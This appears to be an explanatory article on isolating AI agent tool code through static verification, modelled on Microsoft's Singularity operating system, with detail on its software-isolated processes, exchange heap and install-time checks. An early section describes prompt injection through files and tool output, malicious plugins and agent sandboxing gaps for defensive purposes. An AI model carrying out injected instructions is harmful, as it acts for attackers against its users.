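# Isolating AI agent tool code by static verification instead of hardware memory protection

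## Agent tool code, ordinary process isolation, and the question

An operating system has to stop the programs it runs from reading or damaging one another's memory. Almost all operating systems leave this to the processor, which gives each program a separate view of memory and blocks access to the rest. Language-based isolation instead enforces this separation through the rules of a programming language. The system accepts only programs written in a language that gives them no way to reach another program's memory, and it checks each program against those rules. It can then run many programs in one shared memory with no hardware barrier between them. Singularity, which Microsoft Research began building in 2004, applied this to a whole operating system. Microsoft says Singularity uses type-safe languages to give its "software-isolated processes" the isolation guarantees of ordinary processes.

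AI agents now run a lot of code that no person has reviewed, some of it written seconds earlier. Could static verification like Singularity's contain that code, so that agents don't need hardware memory protection to isolate each piece?

### What agents run

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that acts on the model's output. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The program, or runtime, sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the runtime executes it, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

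A tool is an executable program with a defined set of arguments. One tool might write a file, another search the web, and another run a shell command. A plugin is a package, usually from a third party, that adds tools to an agent. Many agents also get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside programs and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools over this protocol, on the user's machine or elsewhere. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found that eight support MCP. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likens a tool call to a system call, which is a program's request for a service from its operating system. It likens an MCP server to a device driver, because loading one extends the list of available calls.

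Tool code is any code that an agent causes to run, and when it is written matters a good deal for checking it. A plugin installed beforehand can be checked at installation, and the check stays valid until someone alters the code. A program that the model writes during a task has to be checked just before it runs, while the user waits, and the next program will be different. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes single tasks in which package installs, test runs, downloads and generated Python snippets may follow one another dozens of times a minute.

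Plugins and model-written programs also use native libraries, which a compiler has already turned into machine code from a language such as C, and start external programs such as file converters and package installers. A checker for a safe language can verify little of this code, because ordinary machine code no longer contains the type information the checker needs.

A plugin from a third-party marketplace might read one spreadsheet and return a summary to the agent. Such a plugin needs read access to that file and a way to return text. It doesn't need access to the network or the user's other files, or the ability to start programs. But it may well need a native library, because modern spreadsheet files are compressed archives and many languages use compiled C code to decompress them.

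### Why the code counts as hostile

A security design cannot assume that the plugin's author is honest. Pirch and colleagues report that the marketplaces hold over a million "skills", which are written instructions for an agent that can include programs. In February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills.

Code that the model writes deserves the same suspicion because of prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads (a file, a web page, a tool's output) take control of what the model does next. The user's request and the contents of the spreadsheet reach the model as one stream of text, and Li and colleagues stress that the model cannot tell them apart. Even a harmless plugin could copy a stranger's instruction from a cell into its summary, and the next program the model writes might carry out that instruction.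 Pirch and colleagues therefore treat the model as completely untrusted, much as an operating system must stay secure even when someone has deceived its user.

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, distinguishes what an attacker persuades a model to decide from what happens once that decision reaches the operating system. Isolation works on the operating-system side and does not prevent the deception itself. Rashidi confirmed four patched vulnerabilities on that side, in agent products or the container software beneath them. One was a code-injection flaw in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that could let code from an untrusted project run before the user had agreed to trust that project.

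### Two ways to keep programs apart

A process is a running program together with the memory and other resources that the operating system has assigned to it. Its address space is the set of memory addresses it can use. These addresses are virtual, so address 5,000 in one process and address 5,000 in another normally refer to different places in the physical memory chips. For each process, the operating system keeps a page table, which maps blocks of virtual addresses (pages, typically four kilobytes each) to physical memory and records whether the process may read, write or execute each one. The memory management unit (MMU), a circuit in the processor, applies this table to the program's memory accesses. If no entry in the table permits an access, the processor stops the instruction and hands control to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which usually ends the program.

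Privilege levels protect the page tables. Kernel-level code can change page tables and control devices directly, but the processor blocks user-level code from doing either. To open a file, a program makes a system call, which switches the processor to kernel level at a fixed entry point, and kernel code then grants or refuses the request. An agent that runs its tools as ordinary processes gets these protections by default. *Quine* (2026), a design that makes every agent a Unix process, relies on them, so a crash in a child agent cannot corrupt its parent's memory.

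A safe language achieves similar isolation by a different method. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) defines such a language as one that can guarantee and verify, through strict type checking and similar means, that a program performs no illegal memory operations. This guarantee depends on type safety and memory safety. Type safety means that a program applies to each value only the operations defined for its type, so it cannot use an integer as a memory address. Memory safety means that a program uses only valid references to memory it was given. In C, the spreadsheet plugin could compute any number and try to read the memory at that address. In the safe part of C# or Java, it holds only references that it got by creating an object or that other code gave it, and reading past the end of an array raises an error. If no code gives it a reference to the agent's passwords,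 it cannot read them, even when they are a few bytes away in the same address space.

Checkers for such languages often work on bytecode, an intermediate form between source code and machine code that consists of instructions for an abstract machine. Bytecode can keep enough type information for the checker to verify it without the source code. A compiler must still translate the bytecode into machine code while preserving the properties the checker verified.

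The two approaches differ in their trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the isolation to hold. With hardware isolation, it includes the processor and the kernel but not the compiler that produced the plugin, because the page table still confines the plugin if the compiler makes an error. With language-based isolation, a compiler error can turn a well-behaved program into machine code that reads another program's memory. In *safeL4*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list Singularity's trusted computing base as its compiler, its bytecode verifier, the runtime support inside each process (including the garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory), the kernel, and any device that can write to memory directly, along with its driver. Although they support safe-language isolation and are building such a system themselves, they conclude that it "significantly increases"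 what an operating system has to trust.

### How agents isolate code in 2026

Most agents that isolate tool code use the operating system's own mechanisms, and some agents have no isolation. Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents for *Inside the Scaffold*. Five run commands in Docker containers, which are processes with a restricted view of the machine's files, network and other processes. OpenAI's Codex CLI uses sandboxing features of Linux and macOS to limit file and network access. Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode run commands in the user's own shell without isolation, and mini-swe-agent starts a new subprocess for each command. Cline records the state of the files after each step so the user can roll back. Moatless Tools can hold edits in memory instead of writing them to disk, and Agentless gives the model no way to run arbitrary commands.

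Barbaste and colleagues, using July 2026 releases, report that Gemini CLI has a cross-platform sandbox, whereas Rombaut found none, perhaps because the releases differ. They also report that Claude Code's operating-system sandbox is opt-in. Claude Code relies heavily on permission settings. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts its graduated modes, which range from full autonomy to approval of every tool call, with Codex-style agents that give each task its own cloud sandbox. The developers of another agent, Pi, deliberately leave out a sandbox. They argue in their documentation that a partial one inside the agent's process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Proponents of language-based isolation have to answer that objection, since its boundary also lies inside shared memory.

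Containers share the host's kernel, so a single kernel vulnerability is enough for code to escape. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) therefore recommends stronger isolation for generated code. The two options are an intermediate kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's system calls, and a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel.

Agents already use language-based isolation, but only to a small extent. IronClaw, one of four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, runs tools in a runtime for WebAssembly, a bytecode format. The runtime limits them to the workspace's files and an approved list of web addresses. These limits don't apply to tools that IronClaw reaches through an MCP server. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) compares its new virtual-machine sandbox for Macs with 21 others on the market, two of which confine code with a language runtime.

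Many users run coding agents without a sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 26 (38.2%) currently ran a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one and 35 (51.5%) had never used one. Of those 35, 60% had never considered it. The survey was informal and recruited through personal contacts, a Zurich start-up community and a university security course, so its percentages can't be generalized to all users. A third of the respondents worked in security, which makes the low rate of sandbox use more striking. However, 26 of the 68 used Codex, and some of them may have been running its built-in sandbox without counting it.

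### The argument and its five conditions

The case for running tool code without hardware protection rests on five conditions:

1. Checked code reaches only its own memory.
2. The check covers all the code that runs.
3. Code can do only what its permissions allow.
4. The checker, the compiler and the runtime are correct.
5. The processor reveals nothing that the language hides.

If all of them hold, tool code can share an address space with the agent and still obtain nothing outside its permissions.

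Suppose the agent holds a password in memory, and the spreadsheet plugin's author wants it. If checked code could reach beyond its own memory, the plugin could read the password directly. If the check missed some of the code, the plugin might obey every rule while its decompression library, compiled from C, overran a buffer and exposed adjacent memory. If permissions were too loose, the plugin could get the password without reading the agent's memory, by using general file access and a network connection to open the file where the user stores it and send it away. A compiler error could remove an array check that the language guarantees. Even if the software had no flaws, the plugin might time its own operations and infer the password from traces that other code leaves in the processor's caches, a leak called a side channel.

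Hardware isolation shares some of these problems. A process with loose permissions can also open the wrong file. Kernels have bugs, and separate address spaces do not by themselves close every side channel. Wang and Zheng, whose sandbox uses ordinary Linux processes, assume a trustworthy kernel and exclude kernel vulnerabilities and side channels from their threat model. The two approaches differ most in coverage. The MMU applies the page table to every instruction the processor executes, so it confines unchecked C libraries and checked plugins alike. Language-based isolation confines only code the checker has examined, and agents routinely call unchecked code.

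One can also accept all five conditions and still want the hardware barrier. Harvard course notes include this question about Singularity: why not use hardware isolation as well, for defence in depth?

Singularity's designers were writing about device drivers and application plug-ins such as browser extensions and spell checkers, which traditionally run inside their host's memory and can crash it when they fail. Their design applies to AI agents only by analogy. The analogy fits the spreadsheet plugin well, since that is effectively an application plug-in, but it fits model-written programs less well because their code does not exist until the task is under way. Pirch and colleagues recommend memory-safe languages for an agent's runtime and a restricted language for its tools, which is part of what Singularity does. But they offer this as one layer among several, and they note that memory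 safety prevents neither prompt injection nor malicious logic in a skill.

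## How Singularity keeps processes apart in one address space

Singularity's design rests on the first of the five conditions, that checked code reaches only its own memory. The project started in 2003, and the team began building the operating system a year later. Hunt and Larus write in *Singularity* that the team wanted to know what a software platform would look like if its designers started from scratch and put dependability and trustworthiness first.

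In *Deconstructing Process Isolation*, Aiken, Fähndrich and colleagues argue that hardware-protected processes have too much overhead to use for every small extension, so developers load extensions directly into the host program's memory. They cite an estimate that faulty device drivers cause 85% of diagnosed Windows crashes. They designed Singularity's processes to have little enough overhead that every plug-in could run in its own. By 2006 the prototype had roughly 300,000 lines of code in Sing#, the team's extension of C#, and included device drivers, a network stack and a file system.

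### The software-isolated process

Aiken and colleagues define a software-isolated process (SIP) as a set of memory pages that belong to it alone and a language safety mechanism that stops its code from accessing any other process's pages. The objects that a program can reach at a given moment make up its object space, and Singularity keeps the object spaces of any two SIPs disjoint. In most other ways a SIP resembles an ordinary process. It has threads and a security identity, and it can fail without causing other processes to fail. Unlike an ordinary process, it cannot share writable memory with another SIP or load or generate code after it starts, and it needs no page table to confine it.

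Most Singularity systems ran in a single address space without virtual memory, according to *Sealing OS Processes to Improve Dependability and Security* (Hunt, Aiken and colleagues, 2006). An address in the spreadsheet plugin's code would then refer directly to a location in physical memory, where the agent's password would also have an address. The kernel's objects, each SIP's objects and the messages in transit occupy separate pages, but there is no hardware barrier between them.

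The SIPs also run at the same privilege level as the kernel, the highest the processor offers (Ring 0 on x86 machines). On Linux or Windows, that would give a plugin control of the whole machine. Singularity can allow this because it verifies beforehand that untrusted code contains no privileged instructions. A call from a SIP to the kernel then takes little more time than an ordinary procedure call.

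Singularity's process isolation depends on a rule its designers call the memory independence invariant. Every pointer a software-isolated process (SIP) can use leads to the SIP's own memory or to a message block it currently owns. The kernel holds no pointers into a SIP's objects either. *An Overview of the Singularity Project* (Hunt, Larus and colleagues, 2005) gives two other reasons for the rule besides security, which are to hide each process's internals and to prevent dangling pointers when a process ends. The rule also lets processes use different runtimes, makes memory ownership clear, and spares the kernel from handling several kinds of pointer.

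### Why checked code cannot reach foreign memory

The plugin never holds a reference to another process's objects. It starts with none, because a new SIP has only its code, a small heap and its initial message connections. After that, it can get another reference in only a few ways. It can copy one it already has or read one out of an object it can already reach, but neither gives it access to new objects. It can create an object, and the runtime returns a reference to fresh space on the plugin's own pages. If those pages are full, the kernel supplies new ones that no other process has. It can call the kernel, but kernel calls pass values and never pointers to objects. It can also receive a message, whose sender gives up access to the contents.

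This reasoning fails if a program can make a reference out of something else. C allows this through a cast that treats a number as a pointer. With one shared address space and no page table, one such cast would give the plugin access to all of memory, so the verifier has to refuse integer-to-pointer casts. Checking the number's value would not help much, because C doesn't track which addresses the plugin is allowed to use. C# has an unsafe variant that permits such casts, and parts of Singularity's kernel use it, but untrusted code in a SIP may not.

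A legitimate reference is still only a starting point. Compiled code reaches memory by taking the address in a reference and adding an offset, and both parts have to be right. For a field of an object, the compiler knows the offset from the object's type and can settle the matter before the program runs. Some accesses depend on values that exist only during execution, so the compiler leaves a test in the code:

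- **Array bounds.** The plugin may compute an index from the spreadsheet's contents. The compiled code compares it with the array's length and raises an exception if it falls outside.
- **Null references.** A null reference points to no object, and an access through it would land near address zero. The 2005 version of Singularity left the first 16 kilobytes of the address space unmapped so that the processor would trap these accesses. A configuration with virtual memory switched off cannot do this and needs a test in software.
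- **Casts between object types.** A variable may have a general type while the program wants to treat its contents as something more specific, such as a spreadsheet cell. The runtime compares the requested type with the object's actual type. Without that test, a program could store a number in a field under one type and read it back as a reference under another, which would be an integer-to-pointer cast by a longer route.

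Singularity must also keep a thread's stack, which holds the local variables of its active functions, from growing into neighbouring memory. It builds stacks from separate segments, and the compiler inserts tests at function calls that might overrun the current segment. If space is short, the kernel adds a segment of at least four kilobytes.

Garbage collection handles the remaining case, a reference to freed memory. The collector reclaims an object only when the program can no longer reach it, so no live reference can point to whatever later occupies that memory.

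Some code inside each SIP must be exempt from these rules. Creating an object means turning raw memory into a typed reference, and Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that this takes trusted, unsafe code, so the runtime is part of the trusted computing base. Drivers are also part of it, because even a driver written entirely in safe code could instruct its device to overwrite any part of memory, and the hardware of the time did not prevent this.

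Plugins also have to refer to kernel objects, such as threads and mutexes (locks that let one thread proceed at a time). A plugin may not hold a pointer to a kernel object, so it gets a handle, which selects a slot in a kernel table that holds the actual reference. The handle has its own opaque type. The plugin can pass it back to the kernel, but the language doesn't let the plugin alter or forge one.

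Hunt and Larus write that the kernel also guards against stale handles by never giving a slot to a different SIP until the first one has ended. Otherwise, a SIP could release a mutex, keep the old handle, and later use it on another SIP's mutex that now occupied the same slot. The kernel does reuse slots within a SIP, where a stale handle can harm only the process that kept it.

Many operating systems offer kernel calls that read or write another process's memory for debugging, and such calls could break the isolation between processes. In Singularity, only two kernel calls affect another process. One creates a child process and the other stops it, and neither changes the child's state while it is running.

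### The exchange heap

To pass the plugin's summary to the agent, Singularity transfers ownership of the data. This is faster than copying large buffers and, unlike sharing, prevents either process from changing the data while the other is using it. Processes keep such data in a separate region of memory called the exchange heap and send blocks of it to one another over channels, which also determine what a process may request.

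A block in the exchange heap may contain numbers, plain structures, arrays and pointers to other blocks in the same heap. It may not contain a reference to an object in any process's private memory, because sending the block would give the receiver a reference into another process's memory. At most one process owns a block at any time. Fähndrich, Aiken and colleagues (2006), in *Language Support for Fast and Reliable Message-based Communication in Singularity OS*, restrict ownership further, to a single thread, which makes the rule easier to check and stops two threads of one process from changing a block at the same time.

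To verify ownership before the program runs, Singularity imposes a stricter rule called linearity, under which a SIP has at most one pointer to each block. When a plugin sends a buffer away, the checker therefore has only one pointer to invalidate. If the plugin could store several pointers to the buffer in its data structures, the checker would have to find them all.

The checker works out which blocks each method (a function in the program) owns at every point. A method gains a block by allocating it, receiving it as a parameter or getting it back from a call. It loses a block by deleting it, returning it or passing it to another method. Most calls only borrow the block, so ownership returns to the caller when the call ends. Methods that send messages carry the annotation `[Claims]`, which means that the caller will not get the block back. The compiler rejects a program that touches a block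 it no longer owns or loses its last pointer to a block without deleting it.

These rules are too strict for some programs, such as those in which several threads in a process need the same message connection. Sing# therefore has a wrapper that can hold one exchange-heap pointer and be stored in an ordinary object. When a thread takes the pointer out, the wrapper is empty, and any other thread that needs the pointer must wait. A programming mistake can leave a thread waiting forever, but it does not give two threads the same block.

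Fähndrich and colleagues ran two separate ownership checkers, one on the source code and one on the compiled bytecode, so that each might catch errors the other missed. Neither checker followed the paths a program takes after an exception, which they admit is a serious shortcoming. Checking those paths would have rejected too many good programs, because their code did not declare which exceptions a method could raise. The team was working on this problem in 2006. For hostile tool code it would be a serious vulnerability, since an attacker could put the forbidden access in an exception handler.

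A program can obey linearity and still leak memory, as Bono and Padovani (2012) found in *Typing Copyless Message Passing* by modeling the exchange heap mathematically. Every connection has two ends, both of which are blocks in the heap. A program can send one end through the other and then close the end it still has. Each step obeys linearity, but no process can now reach the end that was sent, so its memory is lost. Bono and Padovani tightened the type rules to exclude such cases and proved that programs that follow them neither leak memory nor access blocks they don't own. Singularity's compiler already rejected their simplest example, though for a different reason.

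When a process sends a block, the system must look up which process owns the receiving end of the connection and record it as the block's new owner. If the receiving end were moving to a third process at that moment, the system could record the wrong owner. Sing# therefore lets a process give away an end of a connection only when the next step in the agreed protocol is for that end to send. Nothing can then be sending to it during the move, so the system needs no locks.

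### One buffer, from plugin to agent

Suppose the spreadsheet plugin and the agent each run in their own SIP, and the plugin has a summary to deliver.

1. The plugin allocates an array of bytes in the exchange heap. A short header records the array's size and the plugin's process number. Only the plugin may read or write the array.
2. The plugin fills the array with text and calls a helper function to tidy it. The function borrows the array and gives it back. The agent still has no pointer to it.
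3. The plugin sends the array. The sending code finds out which process owns the other end of the channel, writes that process's number into the header, and stores the array's address where the agent will look for it. It does the same relabelling for any further blocks that the message points to. It copies none of the text, so a large message takes about as long as a small one.
4. The plugin may no longer touch the array. One of its variables may still contain the address, but a program that used this variable after the send would have failed to compile, with the error "Accessing dangling reference".
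5. The agent receives the message and becomes the only process that may use the array. It can read it, change it, send it on or delete it.

The hardware does not enforce the fourth step. If an instruction to read the array had remained in the plugin's machine code, the processor would carry it out. A page table would catch the access when it happened, whereas Singularity relies on having ruled it out beforehand.

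If the plugin and the agent shared memory, a hostile plugin could show the agent a harmless summary and replace it just after the agent had checked it. The transfer prevents this because the plugin cannot change the array after sending it. The text may still contain an injected instruction.

This isolation makes more work for programmers, because a host and its plug-in can no longer directly access each other's data structures. Hunt and colleagues measured the extra code needed for Cassini, a small web server that had exchanged data with its plug-ins through a shared object. Moving the plug-ins into separate SIPs added 391 lines to a program of 1,486, or 26%. They suspected that this increase was near the upper limit, since most of the new code was in the host and later plug-ins could reuse it.

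### Ending a process

An agent that runs unreviewed code must be able to stop it at any point. When Singularity kills a SIP, the kernel halts each of the SIP's threads with an exception that skips over the process's stack frames and frees them. The kernel can then reclaim the SIP's memory pages without examining the objects on them, because no other process can have a reference to those objects.

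Each SIP also has its own garbage collector, which collects only that SIP's objects. Singularity offered five kinds of collector. The system's own code used one with very short pauses, and applications usually used a simpler one with less overhead. Kernel calls run on the calling thread's stack and may leave kernel pointers there. The runtime therefore marks where the kernel's part of the stack begins and ends, so that the kernel's collector and the SIP's collector each skip the other's part.

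Blocks in the exchange heap lie outside the dead process's pages, so they must be reclaimed separately. The ownership check ensures that a program that ends normally has already deleted or sent away all its blocks, but a killed program has had no chance to do so. A background thread goes through the list of blocks and reclaims those whose headers name a process that no longer exists.

The agent can still read any messages the plugin sent before it stopped, followed by a notice that the channel has closed. It can then restart the plugin or carry on without it. None of the agent's own data is left half-changed, because the plugin never had access to it.

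### Hardware processes and software fault isolation

A hardware-isolated process can run a program written in any language, but a software-isolated process (SIP) cannot run one written in an unsafe language such as C++. Aiken and colleagues concede this limit but say it caused no trouble in Singularity, where the team wrote nearly everything itself. The limit would matter more for an agent's plugins, which have many authors and use native libraries.

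The language protects memory at a finer grain than the hardware does. An MMU protects whole four-kilobyte pages, while most objects in one set of Java benchmarks averaged well under 50 bytes. Singularity still keeps different software-isolated processes (SIPs) on different pages, mainly so that it can reclaim the pages quickly. This also lets an administrator add hardware protection by putting SIPs into separate address spaces, without changing their code.

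Software fault isolation (SFI) also keeps programs apart inside one address space, but it does not require a safe language. It adds instructions to a program's machine code to confine the program to its own region of memory. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993), Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues gave each untrusted module one segment for code and another for data. All addresses in a segment begin with the same bits. They inserted two instructions before every write or jump whose target they could not verify in advance. The first clears the leading bits of the address, and the second replaces them with the segment's own.

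Suppose the plugin's data segment covers the addresses that begin with 12 in hexadecimal. If the plugin tries to write to address 34005678, the inserted code changes the target to 12005678, so the plugin damages only its own data. Jumping past the inserted instructions directly to the write doesn't get around this, because the write takes its address from a processor register that only the inserted code may change and that always holds an address in the plugin's data segment.

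Confining writes and jumps in this way slowed the test programs by about 4% on average. A confined module could still read the agent's password, and Wahbe and colleagues note that blocking reads as well slows execution further.

SFI confines a program to a region of memory but does not make the program correct. A C library inside the region can still overrun a buffer and corrupt the plugin's other data, whereas a safe language would prevent the overrun. Aiken and colleagues mention that SFI could confine unsafe code within a SIP, but they prefer a well-implemented safe language, which they consider faster and less prone to defects.

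McCamant and Morrisett point out in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* that the original technique also suited only processors with simple, regular instruction sets. Instructions on x86 processors vary in length, so a jump can land in the middle of one and make the processor read different instructions from the same bytes. Later work dealt with this, and *Native Client* used SFI to run untrusted x86 code for browser-based applications.

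### Earlier safe-language systems

Before Singularity, Cedar, Oberon and the Lisp Machines had already used safe languages to run all their programs in one address space. But those systems encouraged programs to share objects and used a single garbage collector for everything. When a program ended, the collector could reclaim only the objects that nothing else referred to, so one leftover pointer from another program could keep an object in memory.

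Sharing objects weakens isolation even when programs cannot forge references. In the 2005 overview, Hunt and colleagues explain that an object shared by two programs may lead to a chain of other objects through which one program can reach the other's private data. Reflection, which lets a running program inspect and use the internals of objects, can then bypass the limits that programmers set on those objects. Java and Microsoft's .NET runtime added elaborate permission systems to contain the problem. Singularity avoided it by not letting any object cross the boundary between processes.

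SPIN, a research system from the 1990s, ran ordinary programs behind hardware protection and ran extensions written in the safe language Modula-3 inside the kernel. An extension could work directly on kernel data, so a malicious one could corrupt that data without breaking the language's rules, and one that failed could leave it half-updated. Singularity runs each extension in its own software-isolated process (SIP), with no access to its parent's data.

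The J-Kernel divided a single Java virtual machine, the program that executes Java bytecode, into several protection domains. One of its developers was Chris Hawblitzel, who later worked on Singularity. In *Implementing Multiple Protection Domains in Java*, Hawblitzel, Chang and colleagues (1998) observe that unforgeable references are not enough. A safe language by itself cannot revoke a right, limit how much memory a program uses, or end one program cleanly while the others continue. The J-Kernel added references that their owner could revoke and clear rules for ending a domain. Its domains still shared one runtime and one garbage collector, whereas each SIP has its own.

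JX came closest to Singularity. *The JX Operating System*, by Golm, Felser and colleagues, describes an operating system written entirely in Java that relies on type safety instead of the MMU. Processes in JX share no memory. When one calls another, the system copies the arguments and every object they refer to, so both sides have to agree on how objects look in memory. Singularity transfers plain data, which avoids both the copying and the need for a common object format. JX also allows a running process to load more code, which Singularity forbids.

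## What is checked before a program runs, and code written during a task

Type safety protects memory only if the code that runs is the code that passed the checks. Singularity therefore requires a program's code to be final before the program starts. Every program must be installed, and Singularity does most of its checking at that point. Programs that an AI agent writes during a task are harder to fit into this scheme.

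### The manifest

Singularity receives a program as bytecode files and a manifest, which is a machine-checkable declaration of the program's code, the resources it needs and the connections it may make. Hunt and Larus write that no code may run without a manifest. Even the kernel has one, and a user starts a program by invoking its manifest instead of an executable file.

*Solving the Starting Problem* (Spear, Roeder and colleagues, 2006) shows the manifest of a sound card driver. The manifest lists six bytecode files, including the driver, the rules for its channels and the trusted runtime for drivers. It gives the card's identification code and the hardware resources the driver needs, such as an interrupt line and two groups of 16 ports (numbered addresses the processor uses to exchange data with devices). It also declares two channels, one to the kernel and one through which applications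 can request sound.

Developers write these declarations in the driver's source code, and the build tools extract the manifest from them. Singularity also uses them to generate the code that obtains the driver's access to its hardware. The driver can use a port only through an object that the trusted runtime creates, and the runtime creates such objects only for declared ports. A driver therefore cannot use a port that its manifest omits. If the declarations had no effect on the program, they would be unreliable, because a developer could forget to update them or leave something out on purpose.

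A manifest for the spreadsheet plugin would list its bytecode, a channel to the file system and a channel to the agent, but no network channel. The installer could then reject the plugin if its code used one.

### From bytecode to machine code

The bytecode is in Microsoft Intermediate Language (MSIL), the format that Microsoft's .NET compilers produce. Because the checks start from the bytecode, Singularity doesn't have to trust the compiler on the author's machine. Installation has six main steps:

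1. The standard MSIL verifier checks types. It rejects a program that turns an integer into a pointer or a kernel handle, so the plugin cannot invent an address.
2. The ownership checker applies the rules of the exchange heap. It rejects a program that uses a block of memory after sending it to another process.
3. The contract verifier works out which kinds of channel the program uses and whether it follows their protocols. It rejects a program that uses an undeclared kind of channel or sends a message at the wrong point in a conversation.
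4. The installer rejects programs that could execute privileged instructions, which control the processor and its devices.
5. The installer compares the manifest with the machine's hardware and with the manifests of programs already on it. It rejects a driver for a device that the machine lacks, and it rejects two drivers that claim the same hardware unless both declare that they expect to share it.
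6. Bartok, Singularity's optimizing compiler, translates the bytecode and the runtime library into a single machine-code file. The installer records a cryptographic hash of the program, a short value that would no longer match if someone altered the program later.

MSIL is processor-independent, so it has no privileged instructions, such as those for loading a page table or switching off interrupts. A program could reach such instructions only through trusted library code. Singularity keeps some of them in the runtime library for drivers, surrounded by safety checks, and Bartok can copy them into a driver's machine code. An ordinary application may not refer to that library's hardware objects.

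The system checks for hardware conflicts again when it starts, because someone may have added or removed a device. The machine code also still checks array bounds and casts as it runs.

The checks do not prove that a program does what its user wants or ever finishes. A plugin could pass all of them and still return a false summary or loop forever.

### Channel contracts

A channel contract consists of a list of messages and a state machine. Each state determines which messages may come next, which side sends them and which state follows. Basu, Bultan and Ouederni, in *Synchronizability for Verification of Asynchronously Communicating Systems*, give a short contract for a channel between a client and Singularity's file server. With the spreadsheet plugin as the client, it works like this:

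| Current state | Permitted message | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Plugin asks to open a file | Waiting |
| Waiting | Server replies "OK" | Open |
| Waiting | Server replies "error" | End |
| Open | Plugin asks to read | Reading |
| Reading | Server sends data | Open |
| Open | Plugin sends data to write | Open |
| Open | Plugin closes the file | End |

The plugin may not ask to read until the server has opened the file. To enforce this without running the plugin, the checker works out which states the channel could be in at every point in the program, as Fähndrich and colleagues describe. The program fails the check if it contains a read request at a point where the channel could still be in the Waiting state. The checker also detects a plugin that handles the "OK" reply but not the error. A method that takes one end of a channel as a parameter must declare the channel's state, so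 the checker doesn't have to trace every path the program might take to that method.

The contract verifier became available almost a year after the team wrote its first network software and web server. According to Hunt and Larus, it found a bug within seconds that had been in the web server all that time, and it identified the exact circumstances that would trigger it. The programmer had not anticipated that an incoming connection might have no data yet, in which case the network software sends a message called NO_DATA.

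This was an accidental bug in the team's own code, so it is not evidence about hostile programs. Contracts help against hostile programs because a service never has to handle messages that arrive out of order, though it still has to check their contents. The contract permits a request to open a file, but the plugin chooses the file name, so the server must decide whether the plugin may open that file.

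Contracts also limit how many messages can wait unhandled. Basu and colleagues point out that, in the contract above, the plugin could send any number of writes before the server handles the first. Singularity prevents this by requiring every loop in a contract to contain at least one message in each direction. An acknowledgement after each write would satisfy that rule. The system can then reserve all the memory for a channel's messages when it creates the channel, so sending a message never fails for lack of memory.

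Two processes can both follow their contract and still deadlock, each waiting forever for the other. UC Santa Barbara's *Finding and Fixing a Flaw in Microsoft Research's Singularity OS* describes how Tevfik Bultan and Zachary Stengel showed in 2009 that this could happen in Singularity. If a state in the contract allows either process to send next, both may send at once and move to different states, where each waits to receive a message. Bultan and Stengel also found a condition on contracts that rules out such deadlocks. A deadlock doesn't expose the agent's memory, but an agent that waits for a plugin would still need a time limit.

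### Sealed processes

In Singularity, a process cannot load or generate code after it starts, a rule its designers call sealing. Every extension therefore has to run as a new process. Hunt and Larus trace the idea to discussions with a member of the Microsoft Office team who was worried about one plug-in's poor quality.

Hunt and colleagues begin their argument for sealing with program analysis. A tool can draw reliable conclusions about everything a process might do only if it has examined all the code that will run there. In their example, a compiler removes a data field from an operating system's kernel because nothing uses it. A user later loads a driver that does use the field, so the removal turns out to be wrong even though it was correct for the code the compiler had.

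Sealing let Bartok remove much more unused code, because it no longer had to keep library code that a future plug-in might call. The team's web server shrank by 72%, from 2,731 to 765 kilobytes. The plug-in's process needs its own copy of the libraries, but the server and plug-in together were still 54% smaller than the original server alone.

Hunt and colleagues also argue that sealing makes a program's identity meaningful. A publisher's signature on a file is weak evidence of what a process is running if that process can later load other code or modify its own. In a sealed process, the code that the system checked on disk remains the code that runs, so the system can base permissions on it.

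Sealing would be hard to enforce without type safety or hardware protection, because a program that could write to arbitrary addresses could overwrite its own instructions. Type checking, in turn, would be of little use if the program could load unchecked code later. A system can use sealing and keep hardware protection. Hunt and colleagues suggest trying sealing on Windows or Linux, and an agent platform could likewise forbid code loading inside ordinary processes.

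As a result, some common programming techniques no longer work. One is just-in-time compilation, in which a program translates bytecode into machine code while it runs. Another is reflection, which Java and .NET programs can use to generate new code.

Singularity replaces part of reflection with code generation before the program runs. A programmer leaves a placeholder in the source code, and a template called a transform fills it in during compilation or installation. For example, the sound card's driver declares its ports and leaves its setup routine as a placeholder. A transform reads the declarations and generates the routine, which obtains an access object for each port. The system can then verify the generated code like any other. Hunt and Larus call this a partial substitute, because a transform can use only what the program contains before the program runs.

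### How Java, eBPF and WebAssembly check code

Three widely used systems also check bytecode before running it, but they differ in what they check and when.

| System | When it checks | What it establishes beforehand | What it tests during execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity | At installation, for the whole program | Types, message ownership, channel protocols | Array bounds, null references, casts |
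| Java | For each class, usually just before its first use | Types, valid jumps | Array bounds, null references, casts |
| Linux eBPF | When a program enters the kernel | Memory bounds, pointer use, an end to execution | Very little |
| WebAssembly | Normally before any of a module runs | Types, valid jumps and calls | Memory limit, types of indirect calls |

Java's verifier follows the types of values through each method. It rejects a method that uses an integer as an object reference, reads a variable before setting it or jumps into the middle of an instruction. These guarantees resemble those of the MSIL verifier, but Java programs can load classes while they run, including classes that they have just generated. Java can therefore check all the code that runs, but it may never have the whole program's code available at once. Hunt and colleagues object that an analysis tool must then assume,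 perhaps wrongly, that the program won't change between one operation and the next.

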